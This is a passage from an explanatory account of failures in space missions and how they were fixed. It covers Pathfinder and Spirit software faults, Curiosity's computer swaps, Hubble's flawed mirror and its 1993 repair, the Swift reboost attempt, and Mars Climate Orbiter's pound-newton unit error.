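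Engineers could tell from the resets which task had been late, but not why. The software included a logging tool that recorded what each task was doing, but its output was too large to send from Mars. The team therefore ran the same activities repeatedly on a copy of the system at JPL, where the software would save the log as soon as the error occurred. They reproduced the error in less than 18 hours and found the inversion in the log.

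The lock was part of VxWorks, Pathfinder's commercial operating system. To improve performance, its maker, Wind River, had left priority inheritance off by default for this kind of lock. Pathfinder's engineers turned it on by changing one global setting. Because the setting affected every lock of that kind, they asked Wind River to analyse the possible side effects and tested the change extensively before sending it. They transmitted only the differences between the old and new software, and a program on board checked and applied them. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Woehr, 1999) reports that the team kept one of the two original copies of the software on board throughout.

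The team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. They gave it a low priority because they were focused on the landing software and knew that the craft could recover from a reset. They had tested its ability to go through several resets during the descent. Their tests before launch went only as high as the data rates they expected, and the lander exceeded those rates on Mars. According to McHale (1997), in *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch*, JPL had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at once.

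"We had our priorities right," Reeves concludes. He is judging his own team, but the outcome supports him, since the resets delayed work without endangering the lander. However, his reasoning holds only if a restart clears the error, and on the rover Spirit in 2004, the error came back with each restart.

### Launching before the software is finished

During the seven-month flight to Mars, Pathfinder's engineers also wrote new landing software that coped better with noise and possible interruptions in the radar's readings. *Pathfinder's Mars Landing* (Manning, 2013) describes a scare caused by having two versions on board. Half an hour before the craft was due to enter the atmosphere, telemetry showed that some valves had stayed open when engineers expected them to close. The valves were not critical, but the old software used to behave this way, so the computer might have started the wrong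 version.

Engineers had barely ten minutes to send a restart command, which would take eleven minutes to arrive. Restarting a healthy computer so close to entry was dangerous, and the craft was not set up to transmit its software's version number. However, the software padded its transmissions with filler text, and in the new version the team had added the name of Jordan Kaplan, a colleague who had died that April. An engineer decoded the filler and found his name, which showed that the new version was running, so the team did not restart the computer. Pathfinder landed successfully.

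Launch opportunities to Mars come only about every 26 months, but engineers can send new software to a spacecraft by radio after launch. In Woehr's interview, Reeves says that changing software in flight is standard procedure, partly because JPL and several companies have had trouble finishing it before launch.

By early 2003, months before Spirit and Opportunity left Earth, the project team recognised that the software for landing and early work on the surface would not be ready in time. Managers decided to launch anyway and replace all of the software during the flight. Greco and Snyder report in *Operational Modification of the Mars Exploration Rovers Flight Software* that engineers completed the replacement in December 2003, about a month before the first landing. The decision gave the programmers several more months, but each rover left Earth without the software it needed to land and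 depended on a working command link to receive it.

### Spirit's restart loop

Spirit landed on 4 January 2004. On 21 January, its 18th *sol*, or Martian day, its signal stopped 14 minutes early. Controllers first blamed bad weather at the antenna in Canberra. Over the next two days, some commands produced a plain radio tone and others got no response. On sol 20, controllers received telemetry showing that the computer had restarted many times.

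Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace the fault to how the software handled files. Spirit stored its data in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. At every start, a commercial software library read the directories in flash and built an index of them in working memory. When someone deleted a file, the library marked it as deleted but kept its entry in the index. If engineers deleted 990 files from a directory of 1,000, the directory would still need space for 1,000 entries.

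Two configuration errors made this flaw dangerous. The library began with 256 kilobytes of working memory, but its settings let it take more in steps of 256 kilobytes, without limit. The computer normally had a little over 4 megabytes free, enough for about 16 steps. Once that ran out, the attempt to create or write a file should simply have failed. Instead, a wrong setting in another library silently suspended the task that had requested the memory. The result was a loop:

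1. The computer started and built the index, which used up the free memory.
2. A task tried to create a file, could not get the memory it needed, and stopped.
3. A health monitor detected the stopped task and requested a restart.
4. The computer restarted after a delay of 15 minutes or an hour, which was meant to give controllers time to intervene.

The computer loaded alternate copies of its software as it restarted, but this did not help because every copy read the same directories in flash memory.

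The stopped task was also holding a lock, as the weather task had on Pathfinder, and this one controlled access to the file systems. The shutdown procedure needed that lock and would wait for it forever, so Spirit's electronics stayed on at night and drained the batteries. On sol 20 controllers commanded the rover to shut down, and fifty minutes later they told it to send a tone to check whether the shutdown had worked. The tone arrived, so the rover was still on.

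Early the next morning, a separate circuit board that protects the batteries disconnected them before they drained completely. That finally turned off the electronics, and the computer started again when sunlight reached the solar panels.

By then the team suspected the flash memory or the software that used it, because Spirit had sent none of the recorded data it kept there. For more than two and a half hours on sol 21, controllers repeatedly sent a command to start the computer without flash. Hardware alone processed this command, so it did not depend on the failing software. The command set a few bits in a register, which the software read as it started. The software then created a small, empty file system in working memory with the same name as the one in flash, which let the other programs run unchanged.

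Engineers called this state "crippled mode". Once Spirit was in it, they commanded the rover to shut down for 24 hours. Half an hour later, they commanded it to send a tone. They received none, which confirmed that the shutdown had worked. Opportunity was then less than 12 hours from landing.

Crippled mode, an idea that came from Pathfinder, let controllers start Spirit's computer without one of its normal parts. Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without it. The onboard monitor detected the fault on the first day, but it could only restart the computer, which made things worse. Controllers took three sols to work out what was happening, while a circuit board kept the batteries from draining completely. They could then use crippled mode immediately because earlier engineers had prepared it.

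Restoring Spirit to normal operation took longer. The register lost its contents whenever the power went off, so controllers had to repeat the command every morning. On sol 27 they deleted many files and directories left over from the software Spirit had used at launch, and the computer then started normally. But the earlier failures had corrupted some data, so the team decided to erase the flash memory completely.

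Part of Spirit's software was also stored in flash memory. On sol 32 engineers copied the software into working memory as a backup, then erased the flash in small sections. After each section the computer checked both stored copies of the software and would have stopped erasing if it had found damage. Spirit created a new file system as it restarted, and scientific work resumed on sol 33.

In April 2004 engineers installed new software that removed the entries of deleted files, limited how long the shutdown procedure would wait for the file system, and made the computer enter crippled mode automatically after repeated resets. They did not cap the library's memory, although Reeves and Neilson call that the correct design. A cap might have exposed other untested behaviour, and testing it would have delayed the new software on rovers with a limited life. Controllers instead monitored the free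 memory on both rovers and planned to stop activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes.

Engineers could have found this fault before launch. Some developers knew the library might take extra memory and planned to measure how much, but never finished. Telemetry from one rehearsal showed free memory falling, but nobody analysed it until after the fault on Mars. The rehearsals also produced fewer files than the real mission, and a test of more than 11 sols would not have fitted the schedule. Reeves and Neilson mainly blame that schedule, which allowed three years from concept to launch.

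### Curiosity's two computers

The rover Curiosity landed in August 2012 with two main computers, A and B. On 27 February 2013 computer A reported errors in its flash memory. Several software tasks had stopped, and the computer could not shut down for its normal recharging session. Curiosity's nuclear generator produces about 100 watts, too little for the rover's busiest periods, so batteries supply the rest. The watchdog timers should have forced a restart, but the software kept resetting them. The rover could have run out of power within three to six days.

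Controllers faced another deadline because in 35 days Mars would pass behind the Sun as seen from Earth, leaving them unable to send commands for 25 sols. Within 16 hours of the first error message, they bypassed the software and commanded a switch to computer B. JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) announced the change on 28 February, and JPL's *Curiosity Resumes Science Investigations* (2013) reported that scientific work had resumed by 25 March. Engineers revealed years later that the incident had almost ended the mission, according to *Curiosity Rover Activates Backup 'Brain' on Mars*.

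Computer B offered only partial protection, because it had the same software and the same type of flash memory. Engineers still had to diagnose A, which was possible because A could send data about its condition even when its main software was not running. The errors came from a single memory chip. Engineers isolated the bad part of the flash and restarted A with a file system half the original size. They also added a watchdog timer that limits how long the computer can stay on.

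In September 2018, Curiosity's computer B stopped storing science data and some engineering data. Controllers switched back to computer A in October to examine B. Computer A then reset itself in February 2019 and again in March. By that time engineers had isolated the bad areas of B's memory, and controllers returned the rover to B (JPL, *Curiosity Resumes Operations After Switching Computers*, 2019).

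One of the two computers also had a critical flash memory failure. *R-Hope* (Peper, Byrne and Holloway, 2021) describes moving the computer's files to another memory chip with only 1.5 percent of the capacity. The smaller chip was also slower and arranged its data differently, so engineers had to make major changes to the software. They intended the restored computer to serve as a "lifeboat" if the primary computer had problems.

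Curiosity's spare computer kept the rover working while engineers examined the other computer. The faults they found were limited enough for that computer to return to service.

### Upgrades to working rovers

Engineers also change software on rovers that are working well. Between 3 and 7 April 2023, Curiosity's team installed an update with about 180 changes, which it had been planning since 2016. JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Mars Rover Gets a Major Software Upgrade* (2023) explains that the update lets the rover process images faster, cutting its stops between sections of a drive from a full minute to a moment or two. Other changes reduce steering to slow wear on the wheels, whose treads had begun to break in 2013.

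Greco and Snyder describe how JPL installed such updates on Spirit and Opportunity. A complete replacement was about 8 megabytes, and a patch in February 2005 was about 2. Controllers transmitted the files on days with few other activities, then set aside another day to assemble and start the new version. With Mars at an average distance, a command responding to an event there would arrive at least 30 minutes after the event, so controllers sent a sequence that checked the result of each step and stopped if anything had failed.

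A software upgrade can still trigger a fault. On 7 November 2013, Curiosity entered safe mode a few hours after receiving new software. An error in the rover's software had left a faulty catalogue file, and the computer restarted when the new version processed it. *Mars Rover Curiosity Recovers from Software Glitch* (Wall, 2013) reports that engineers reproduced the problem on the ground the next day and restored normal operations on 10 November. Jonathan Denison, who led Curiosity's engineering operations team in 2023, said of that year's update that "the idea of hitting the install button was a little scary".

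| Software change | Reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder, flight to Mars, 1996–97 | Better landing software and corrections | Development continued after launch |
| Pathfinder, 1997 | Priority inversion | Repair of a fault |
| Spirit and Opportunity, December 2003 | Landing and surface software unfinished at launch | Planned before launch |
| Spirit and Opportunity, April 2004 | Improvements to surface work and changes prompted by Spirit's fault | Planned upgrade with repairs added |
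| Spirit and Opportunity, February 2005 | Better driving | Planned upgrade |
| Curiosity, April 2023 | Faster driving, less wheel wear and corrections | Mainly a planned upgrade |

Only Pathfinder's change of setting was purely a response to a fault that had disrupted the mission. The planned updates show that engineers can routinely change software on another planet. They are weaker evidence of how often a patch can save a failing craft, because engineers prepared them for working rovers and could choose when to install them.

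### Two rover problems in 2026

On 25 April 2026 Curiosity's drill pulled a 13-kilogram rock out of the ground, and the rock stuck to it. Vibrating the drill did not help. NDTV's *NASA's Curiosity Rover Unexpectedly Uproots Rock During Drill On Mars* reports that engineers got the rock off on 1 May by tilting, rotating and vibrating the drill while spinning the bit. The rover could already make all of these movements.

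A radio fault on the rover Perseverance has been harder to fix. The rover normally sends large amounts of data through spacecraft orbiting Mars. On 30 October 2026, the radio it uses for this stopped sending regular signals to the main computer. After 25 missed signals, or about 100 seconds, the computer switched to the backup radio and put the rover into safe mode. Engineers brought the rover out of safe mode, but Discover's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue* reports that they then found the backup radio transmitting at about half its expected power.

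NASA stopped using both radios as a precaution. Perseverance can still communicate directly with Earth, but much more slowly, so engineers have reserved that link for diagnosis and paused scientific work. On 19 November NASA hoped to resume science before the end of the month, but it had not announced a return to normal operations by 30 November, according to Techno-Science's *Series of failures on Mars*. The problem was detected quickly and commands still reach the rover, but engineers have yet to find a remedy.

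### Opportunity and the dust storm

Opportunity worked for more than 14 years on a mission planned for 90 days. In June 2018 a dust storm spread across Mars and darkened the sky above the solar-powered rover. Scientific American's *Lost Opportunity* recounts that on 10 June controllers commanded it to photograph the Sun and return telemetry. They received its last signal that day. Eos' *The Opportunity rover on Mars* explains that the batteries could no longer charge and the rover went into hibernation.

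Spirit had also run short of power in 2004, but sunlight restarted it the next morning, and controllers could then send a command to stop the software from draining its batteries. The storm that blocked Opportunity's sunlight lasted around three months. Controllers knew about the danger, but they could not supply power from Earth, and the rover could not receive commands without it.

Engineers kept trying to restore contact with Opportunity after the storm ended. JPL sent more than a thousand commands, the last on 12 February 2019, and the next day NASA declared the mission over. Nobody knows exactly why the rover stayed silent. Dust may have settled on its solar panels and kept its power too low. The Weather Network's *Opportunity lost* also raises the possibility that the rover had power but tried to communicate at the wrong times. A windy season that began in November 2018 might have cleared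 the panels, but it ended in January without any signal from the rover.

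## The Hubble mirror and repairs by astronauts

A radio command cannot replace a broken part. Engineers worked around Voyager 1's dead memory chip, but they could not wipe the dust off Opportunity's solar panels. The Hubble Space Telescope is one of the few spacecraft that people have repaired by hand. NASA launched it into Earth orbit on 24 April 1990, found within weeks that it could not focus properly, and sent astronauts to fit new optics in December 1993.

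### A mirror polished to a faulty template

Hubble collects light with a concave glass mirror 2.4 metres across. The Perkin-Elmer Corporation in Connecticut began grinding it in December 1978 and finished polishing it in April 1981. Opticians repeatedly measure the shape of such a mirror by reflecting light off its surface, then polish away glass where the surface is too high, so an error in the measurement can lead them to polish the mirror into the wrong shape.

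A spherical mirror is easy to measure but gives poor images. Hubble's mirror is a hyperboloid, which is slightly flatter towards the edge than a sphere. To measure this shape, opticians use a *null corrector*, a set of small optics that adjusts a beam of light so that a mirror of the intended shape looks like a sphere. Perkin-Elmer built a new kind of null corrector from two small mirrors and a lens, and the distances between them had to be correct to within 0.01 millimetres. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (Allen, Angel and colleagues, 1990) found that the lens was about 1.3 millimetres too far from one of the mirrors, which is 130 times the tolerance.

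The report comes from a board that NASA set up in July 1990 under Lew Allen, the director of JPL. The board found the null corrector still in its test chamber, just as Perkin-Elmer had left it in 1982. Important records were missing, so the board had to reconstruct how the lens came to be in the wrong place. Technicians had set the lens's position with a metal rod of known length, by reflecting a beam of light off the rod's end. To keep the beam centred, they covered the end with a cap that had a small hole in it. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away beside the hole. The beam most likely reflected off this bare patch instead of the rod, which put the measurement out by 1.3 millimetres. The board tried the procedure with the original equipment and found that the mistake was easy to make.

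Technicians inserted spacers because the adjusting screws could not move the lens far enough to reach the position given by the measurement. This was a clue at the time that the measurement was wrong. A NASA representative remembered approving a formal review of the change, but the board found no record of one.

Perkin-Elmer then polished the mirror to the wrong shape. The surface matched the null corrector's template to about 9 nanometres on average, which was more accurate than the contract required.

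The size of the error follows from the board's figures. At a distance r from the centre, the depth of such a mirror is approximately

z = r² ÷ 2R + (1 + K) × r⁴ ÷ 8R³

R is the radius of curvature at the centre, about 11.04 metres. K, the conic constant, determines how much the surface flattens towards the edge. K was meant to be −1.0023, but in the finished mirror it was −1.0132. At the edge, where r is 1.2 metres, r⁴ ÷ 8R³ is 0.193 millimetres. Multiplying that by the difference in K, 0.0109, gives an error of 2.1 micrometres. NASA's *Space Shuttle Mission STS-61 Press Kit* (1993) describes the edge as too flat by one-fiftieth of the width of a human hair.

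A correct mirror brings all the light from a star to one point. The edge of Hubble's mirror was too flat, so light from the edge came to a focus farther away than light from near the centre, a defect called *spherical aberration*. The main mirror alone put these two points only about a third of a millimetre apart. But Hubble's smaller second mirror enlarges the image 10.4 times, which stretches distances along the beam by the square of that, or about 109 times. The gap at the cameras was therefore nearly 4 centimetres, and some of the light was out of focus wherever engineers set the focus.

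NASA had specified that 70 percent of a star's light should fall within a circle 0.1 arcseconds in radius (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In orbit, the same share of the light spread over a circle 0.7 arcseconds in radius, which has 49 times the area.

### Tests that showed the error

Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that showed the flaw before launch. The table gives their accuracy in wavelengths of the red test laser (about 633 nanometres).

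| Instrument | Purpose | Accuracy | Result | Perkin-Elmer's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main null corrector, with two mirrors and a lens | Guide and approve the final polishing | Intended to be 0.01, in fact wrong by about 0.4 | Almost perfect mirror | Trusted completely |
| Older type of null corrector, made only of lenses | Early polishing, and later the curvature at the centre | 0.02 | Error of about 0.4 | Less precise, so unreliable |
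| Inverse null corrector, which imitates a perfect mirror | Align the main null corrector | 0.14 | Clear error in the main null corrector | Faulty itself |

The lens-only instrument was not precise enough to show that the mirror met its specification, but the error it found was 20 times larger than its own inaccuracy, which was enough to show that something was badly wrong. According to Allen and colleagues, Perkin-Elmer ignored the instrument because of its limited precision. A perfect mirror would have passed both tests, so the disagreement meant that at least one instrument was wrong. Perkin-Elmer assumed, without checking, that the main one was right.

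Engineers had designed the main null corrector so that they could remeasure its spacings at any time. But when they adapted it from a smaller prototype, they lengthened the measuring rod, which no longer fitted into the assembled instrument. Nobody measured the lens's position again until 1990.

The conflicting results deeply worried some of the technical staff. They raised their concerns with the head of measurement and their division manager, but the matter went no further. The division worked behind a locked door, and Perkin-Elmer's engineering managers, with NASA's agreement, kept quality inspectors out of key areas. The Los Angeles Times (November 1990) reported Allen's account that senior personnel had attributed the data to faulty test equipment. People also discounted warnings before NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999.

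NASA could have caught the error in other ways. It had paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror, which Kodak tested with two null correctors of a different design. The board had every reason to think the spare was the right shape, and NASA could have used either Kodak's mirror or its instruments to check Perkin-Elmer's. A full optical test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the telescope assembly. Managers thought a cheaper, coarser test would be pointless, although it would have revealed an error this large. Late in the project an advisory group urged simple tests for gross mistakes. By then the estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold and the programme was at risk of cancellation, and managers did not act on the advice.

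The prospect of repairs in orbit may also have made NASA less careful. Tatarewicz writes in *The Hubble Space Telescope Servicing Mission* that planners in the 1970s expected the space shuttle to visit roughly every two and a half years, and that this let them relax expensive design work and testing before launch. The board blames reliance on a single instrument, poor communication, and pressure over cost and schedule, and does not name the prospect of repairs as a cause.

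### Optics with the opposite error

After the first blurred images from orbit, controllers moved and tilted Hubble's second mirror, which would have corrected a simple misalignment, but the blur remained. Its shape helped engineers trace the fault to the main mirror. A badly shaped second mirror would also have given stars away from the centre of the view a large, comet-like flare, and the engineers found no significant flare. NASA announced the flaw in June 1990.

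Commands from the ground could not remove the error. Computer processing sharpened the images of bright objects, and astronomers did some useful work in ultraviolet light. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the flaw threatened as many as half of the planned observations.

Astronauts could not replace the main mirror in orbit, but they could replace the instruments behind it. Engineers could give the new instruments small mirrors with an error equal and opposite to the main mirror's. To do this, they had to know the flaw exactly, and they could measure it in two independent ways, from Hubble's images and from the equipment in Connecticut. The board refused to allow any test that might disturb the null correctors, because they were the only direct record of the mirror's shape.

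Perkin-Elmer's careful polishing made the error easier to correct, because the error was the same in every direction from the centre and the surface was otherwise very smooth. Random bumps of the same height would have been much harder to fix. In July 1990 a panel of optical experts concluded that Hubble could still meet its original targets with suitably altered instruments.

NASA was already preparing the Wide Field and Planetary Camera 2 to replace Hubble's main camera, and the camera's team redesigned its internal optics to cancel the flaw. For three other instruments, engineers built COSTAR (Corrective Optics Space Telescope Axial Replacement), a unit about the size of a large refrigerator. NASA describes it as five pairs of small mirrors that corrected the light before it entered the instruments. To make room for COSTAR, astronauts had to permanently remove a fourth instrument, the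 High Speed Photometer.

Hubble's main mirror is still the wrong shape, but every instrument installed after 1993 had its own correction built in. By 2009 the telescope no longer needed COSTAR, and astronauts brought the device back to Earth. NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw* notes that it is now on display at the National Air and Space Museum in Washington.

### The spacewalks of December 1993

The shuttle Endeavour took off on 2 December 1993 with a crew of seven. Two days later the crew caught Hubble with the shuttle's robotic arm and fixed it upright in the cargo bay. Four of the astronauts then worked on it in alternating pairs, for about 35 hours in all.

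| Spacewalk | Astronauts | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hoffman and Musgrave | New gyroscopes |
| 2 | Thornton and Akers | New solar arrays |
| 3 | Hoffman and Musgrave | New camera and magnetometers |
| 4 | Thornton and Akers | COSTAR |
| 5 | Hoffman and Musgrave | New electronics for the solar arrays |

Much of this work was unrelated to the mirror. The old solar arrays flexed each time Hubble passed from cold shadow into sunlight, and NASA feared this was weakening them, so it made replacing them its top priority. NASA's *STS-61 Space Shuttle Program Mission Report* also lists fuse plugs and a spectrograph repair among the crew's tasks.

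NASA planned for partial success. At a minimum, it required three gyroscope units of a newer design and either the new camera or COSTAR working. The two corrections were separate, so if one had failed, Hubble would still have had at least one instrument that could focus.

Engineers finished testing the repairs in January 1994. Tatarewicz reports that Hubble performed far better than they had expected and, over the following year, produced results that would have been impossible before the repairs. He says that whether the repairs fully restored the performance NASA had originally planned depends on the criteria.

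Visits by astronauts were expensive. NASA's *HST Programs & STS-103 Costs* (1999) puts the cost of the December 1999 servicing mission at $205 million, including $110 million for the shuttle flight.

### Designing for repair

The repair depended on decisions NASA made long before anyone knew about the flaw. Hubble orbited about 600 kilometres up, where the shuttle could reach it, and its designers had made many of its parts replaceable by astronauts. NASA removed some of those parts from the plans to save money, but reinstated some after a budget crisis in 1983. Planning for the first servicing mission began in 1988, two years before launch.

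The telescope and the shuttle had been closely linked since the early 1970s. NASA could justify such an expensive telescope only if it worked for many years, which required maintenance. NASA also needed missions for the shuttle that ordinary rockets could not do, and maintaining the telescope was one.

None of these plans covered a faulty main mirror. Designers expected astronauts to replace worn-out parts and install better instruments, and the same access let them correct for the mirror's flaw. Voyager 1's unused memory similarly helped engineers recover from an unforeseen fault in 2024.

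Hubble also had plenty of time for a repair. The flaw in its mirror would not get worse, and the telescope could do some science during the more than three and a half years it waited for help. The shuttle was less dependable. NASA halted all shuttle flights after the loss of Challenger in 1986, so astronauts could not have reached a telescope already in orbit until flights resumed.

NASA took a different approach with the James Webb Space Telescope, which it launched in December 2021 without any plan for servicing. Webb observes infrared light and has to stay very cold, so it operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where the shuttle could never have gone. Its designers built some means of repair into the telescope. Engineers can adjust the 18 segments of its main mirror by sending commands to motors behind them. In 2017 engineers also tested the assembled mirrors and instruments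 together for about 100 days in a very cold vacuum chamber. This was much closer to the complete test that Hubble never had.

Webb cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade later than NASA first planned. Only part of that cost and delay came from the need to get everything right before launch, because the telescope's folding mirror and tennis-court-sized sunshield would have been difficult to build even if astronauts could have visited to repair it.

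### Hubble without the shuttle

Astronauts returned to Hubble in 1997, 1999, 2002 and 2009 to install better instruments and replace ageing parts. NASA cancelled the last visit after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, but a later administrator reinstated it. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, and nobody has serviced Hubble since 2009.

Hubble's gyroscopes, which it uses to aim, have kept wearing out. After trouble with one of the last three, controllers switched the telescope in June 2024 to a backup mode that limits some observations. CBS News' *Hubble Space Telescope faces setback, but should keep working for years* reports that NASA expected this mode to keep the telescope productive into the 2030s.

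Hubble's orbit sets a more definite limit on its life. The telescope has no engine, and the thin upper atmosphere slows it, so it has sunk to an altitude of about 470 kilometres. In 2024 NASA calculated that it would stay up until at least 2035. By July 2026 the forecast was worse, with a 10 percent chance of re-entry by September 2032 and 50 percent by December 2033, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA asks companies to boost Hubble to 600 km by 2032* (2026).

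In 2022 Jared Isaacman, an entrepreneur who had commanded a private spaceflight, proposed using a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule to raise Hubble's orbit. NASA studied the idea and turned it down in 2024. Mark Clampin, its director of astrophysics, cited technical challenges and the risk of losing a working telescope early. A repair attempt can damage the spacecraft, and NASA had little reason to take that risk while Hubble still had a decade left in orbit.

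### The attempt to save Swift

NASA accepted a much greater risk with the Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory, a smaller telescope launched in 2004 to study gamma-ray bursts, the most powerful explosions known. Like Hubble, Swift has no engine to raise its orbit. Increased solar activity had expanded the upper atmosphere, so Swift was sinking faster than expected. NASA estimated that it would fall below 300 kilometres in October 2026, after which a rescue would probably fail.

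In September 2025 NASA gave Katalyst Space, a company in Arizona, a $30 million contract to build a robotic craft that would grab Swift and push it higher. The company had less than a year to design, build, test and launch it. Swift had no fixtures for another craft to hold. *Katalyst’s LINK On Its Way to Reboost Swift* (2026) explains that the robot, called LINK, was to find places that at least one of its three grippers could hold, then raise Swift's orbit over two to three months. To reduce drag in the meantime, controllers shut down Swift's science instruments in February 2026.

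LINK reached orbit on 3 July 2026. About three weeks later it began to spin uncontrollably, and contact became intermittent. Engineers worked around the clock to fix the problems. On 19 August NASA announced that LINK would not try to capture Swift (Low, 2026, *NASA Updates Next Steps for Commercial Swift Boost Mission*).

Katalyst recovered some use of its craft. Dinner (2026), in *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory*, reported that LINK fired all three of its electric thrusters, unfolded its robotic arms and passed within 12 to 15 kilometres of Swift. It burned up on 25 September. Controllers had turned two of Swift's three instruments back on in late August to gather what data they could. Howell (2026), in *NASA asks industry for ideas about saving Hubble Space Telescope*, reported that Swift was expected to re-enter on 4 November.

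Swift's operators had noticed the problem more than a year before the deadline, and they could still command the telescope. The only remedy was a second spacecraft, LINK, which had faults of its own. Engineers might have fixed them with more time, but Swift was still losing altitude. NASA says the timeline determined every decision about how much risk to accept.

Hubble's operators have more time. On 29 October 2026 NASA, which Isaacman now leads, asked companies for ways to rescue the telescope by 2032 without harming it. They could propose lifting it to at least 600 kilometres, servicing it, or bringing it down safely. At that height, it could stay in orbit for at least another 25 years, according to Інше ТВ's *NASA шукає компанії, які зможуть врятувати телескоп Hubble від знищення* (2026).

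Hubble would be easier for a robot to hold than Swift, because astronauts fitted it with a docking fixture in 2009. Robotic servicing is also further along than it was in 2024. Northrop Grumman has launched a servicing craft in partnership with DARPA, the US military's research agency, and other companies are preparing demonstrations. But BGR's *Astronomers Could Lose Hubble Within A Decade*, published before the 30 November deadline for replies, reports that neither NASA nor the European Space Agency has a spacecraft that could lift Hubble. According to Інше ТВ, NASA also has no approved funding to buy such a mission.

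## Mars Climate Orbiter and other faults that had a deadline

The flaw in Hubble's mirror got no worse during the three and a half years before astronauts corrected for it. Engineers have much less time to fix a fault when a probe is approaching a planet. They can easily correct a small course error a week before arrival, but an hour before may be too late. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter to a course error on 23 September 1999.

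The orbiter left Earth on 11 December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals for Mars Polar Lander, due to arrive ten weeks after it. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built both craft and operated them from Denver, while JPL navigated them from California. To enter orbit, the orbiter had to fire its main engine for 16 minutes. About four minutes into the burn it passed behind Mars, 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and controllers never regained contact.

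### Pounds read as newtons

The orbiter turned itself with reaction wheels. Sunlight pressing on its single solar panel constantly twisted the craft, and the wheels absorbed the twist by spinning faster. Before they reached their limit, small thrusters fired so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know the firing's impulse (force multiplied by time).

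A program on the ground calculated the impulse from each thruster firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification for the file required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) names this as the root cause of the loss. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software modeled each firing at less than a quarter of its real effect.

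Suppose that one firing delivered 1 pound-force second, an invented figure. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch.

| | Real effect | Effect in the navigation software |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 4.45 newton-seconds | 1 newton-second |
| Change in speed (impulse ÷ mass) | 7.1 millimetres per second | 1.6 millimetres per second |
| Drift after 100 days | 61 kilometres | 14 kilometres |

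A single small firing could therefore put the craft 47 kilometres from where the software placed it. The errors didn't simply add up, because the navigators kept re-estimating the path from tracking data and correcting the course. But there were 10 to 14 times more firings than the navigators had expected. They had assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier craft whose symmetrical panels caused much less twisting. The original plan was to turn the orbiter halfway round every day so that the twisting cancelled out. Engineers later decided this was unnecessary and dropped it, but nobody told the navigators.

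### Why tracking did not expose the error

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the file because it had formatting errors. Instead, Lockheed Martin e-mailed them when a firing was taking place, and they estimated its effect themselves. Engineers fixed the format in April 1999. Within a week the navigators could see that the file understated the effect of the firings.

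The navigators could not tell how large the error was. Navigators measure a distant craft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the receiver. Motion across the line of sight produces almost no shift, and the orbiter's thrusters pushed mostly in that direction, so most of the error did not show up in the measurements. The push was also at right angles to the direction of flight, which made the error dangerous because it moved the point of closest approach nearer to Mars.

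There were other clues. The navigators calculated the path from Doppler data, from distance measurements and from both together, and the Doppler-only path consistently passed closer to the planet than the other two. The spacecraft's computer also calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the result to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. According to NASA, comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the mistake.

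In a later report, the same board criticises the decision to rely entirely on tracking a single craft from Earth (NASA, 2000). Mars Polar Lander's navigators planned to track their craft alongside another already orbiting Mars, but that method was not working when Mars Climate Orbiter arrived.

The navigators had noticed that something was wrong, but they dealt with it informally, by e-mail. JPL had a procedure called Incident, Surprise, Anomaly for recording a problem and tracking it until someone resolved it, but some of the team did not know what the procedure was for.

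### The last week

On 15 September the orbiter made its fourth course correction, which aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres. The estimates then fell.

| Source of the figure | Closest approach to the surface |
|---|---|
| Target of the correction on 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before engine start | As low as 110 km |
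| Lowest altitude that engineers thought the craft could survive | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The estimates improved only in the last day, when the pull of Mars became strong enough to show in the tracking data. Even the last estimate was above the survival limit, so on its own it did not require an emergency response. The trend was more worrying, because the estimate had dropped by at least 56 kilometres and then by at least another 40. Two shifts in a row towards the planet look more like a hidden error than ordinary scatter.

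The mission had a fifth course correction in reserve, meant mainly to raise the second pass over Mars, but controllers could also have used it before arrival to reach a safer altitude. The team discussed it shortly before the automatic sequence for entering orbit began, but did not carry it out. NASA's board found that the team had not finished the necessary analysis, tests and procedures, and had no agreed criteria for deciding. By then the automatic sequence left no time to send the commands, make the correction and check the result. Changing the orbit might also have delayed the orbiter past the date when Mars Polar Lander needed it as a relay.

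An earlier correction would have needed a much smaller change in speed. If we ignore the gravity of Mars, moving the path by 100 kilometres takes a sideways change of about 0.17 metres per second a week before arrival, 1.2 metres per second a day before and 28 metres per second an hour before. Corrections of the first two sizes are routine. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* reports a correction of 0.6 metres per second that the lander made on its way to Mars.

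So the orbiter could have been saved until quite late, but the chance passed shortly before anyone proposed a rescue. The team ran out of time to diagnose the error. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancy, and two days later they had found the factor of 4.45. The loss must have made the search more urgent, and the same search might have taken longer during the flight. But because the symptoms appeared in April, it could have taken months and still satisfied the time inequality set out earlier.

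### Eight contributing causes

The board lists eight contributing causes besides the unit error:

1. Nobody detected that the model of the craft's velocity changes was wrong.
2. The navigators did not know the spacecraft well. They joined shortly before launch, and a different team had handled navigation during development.
3. Controllers did not make the fifth correction.
4. Systems engineers, who keep the parts of a project consistent with one another, did not manage the change from development to operations adequately.
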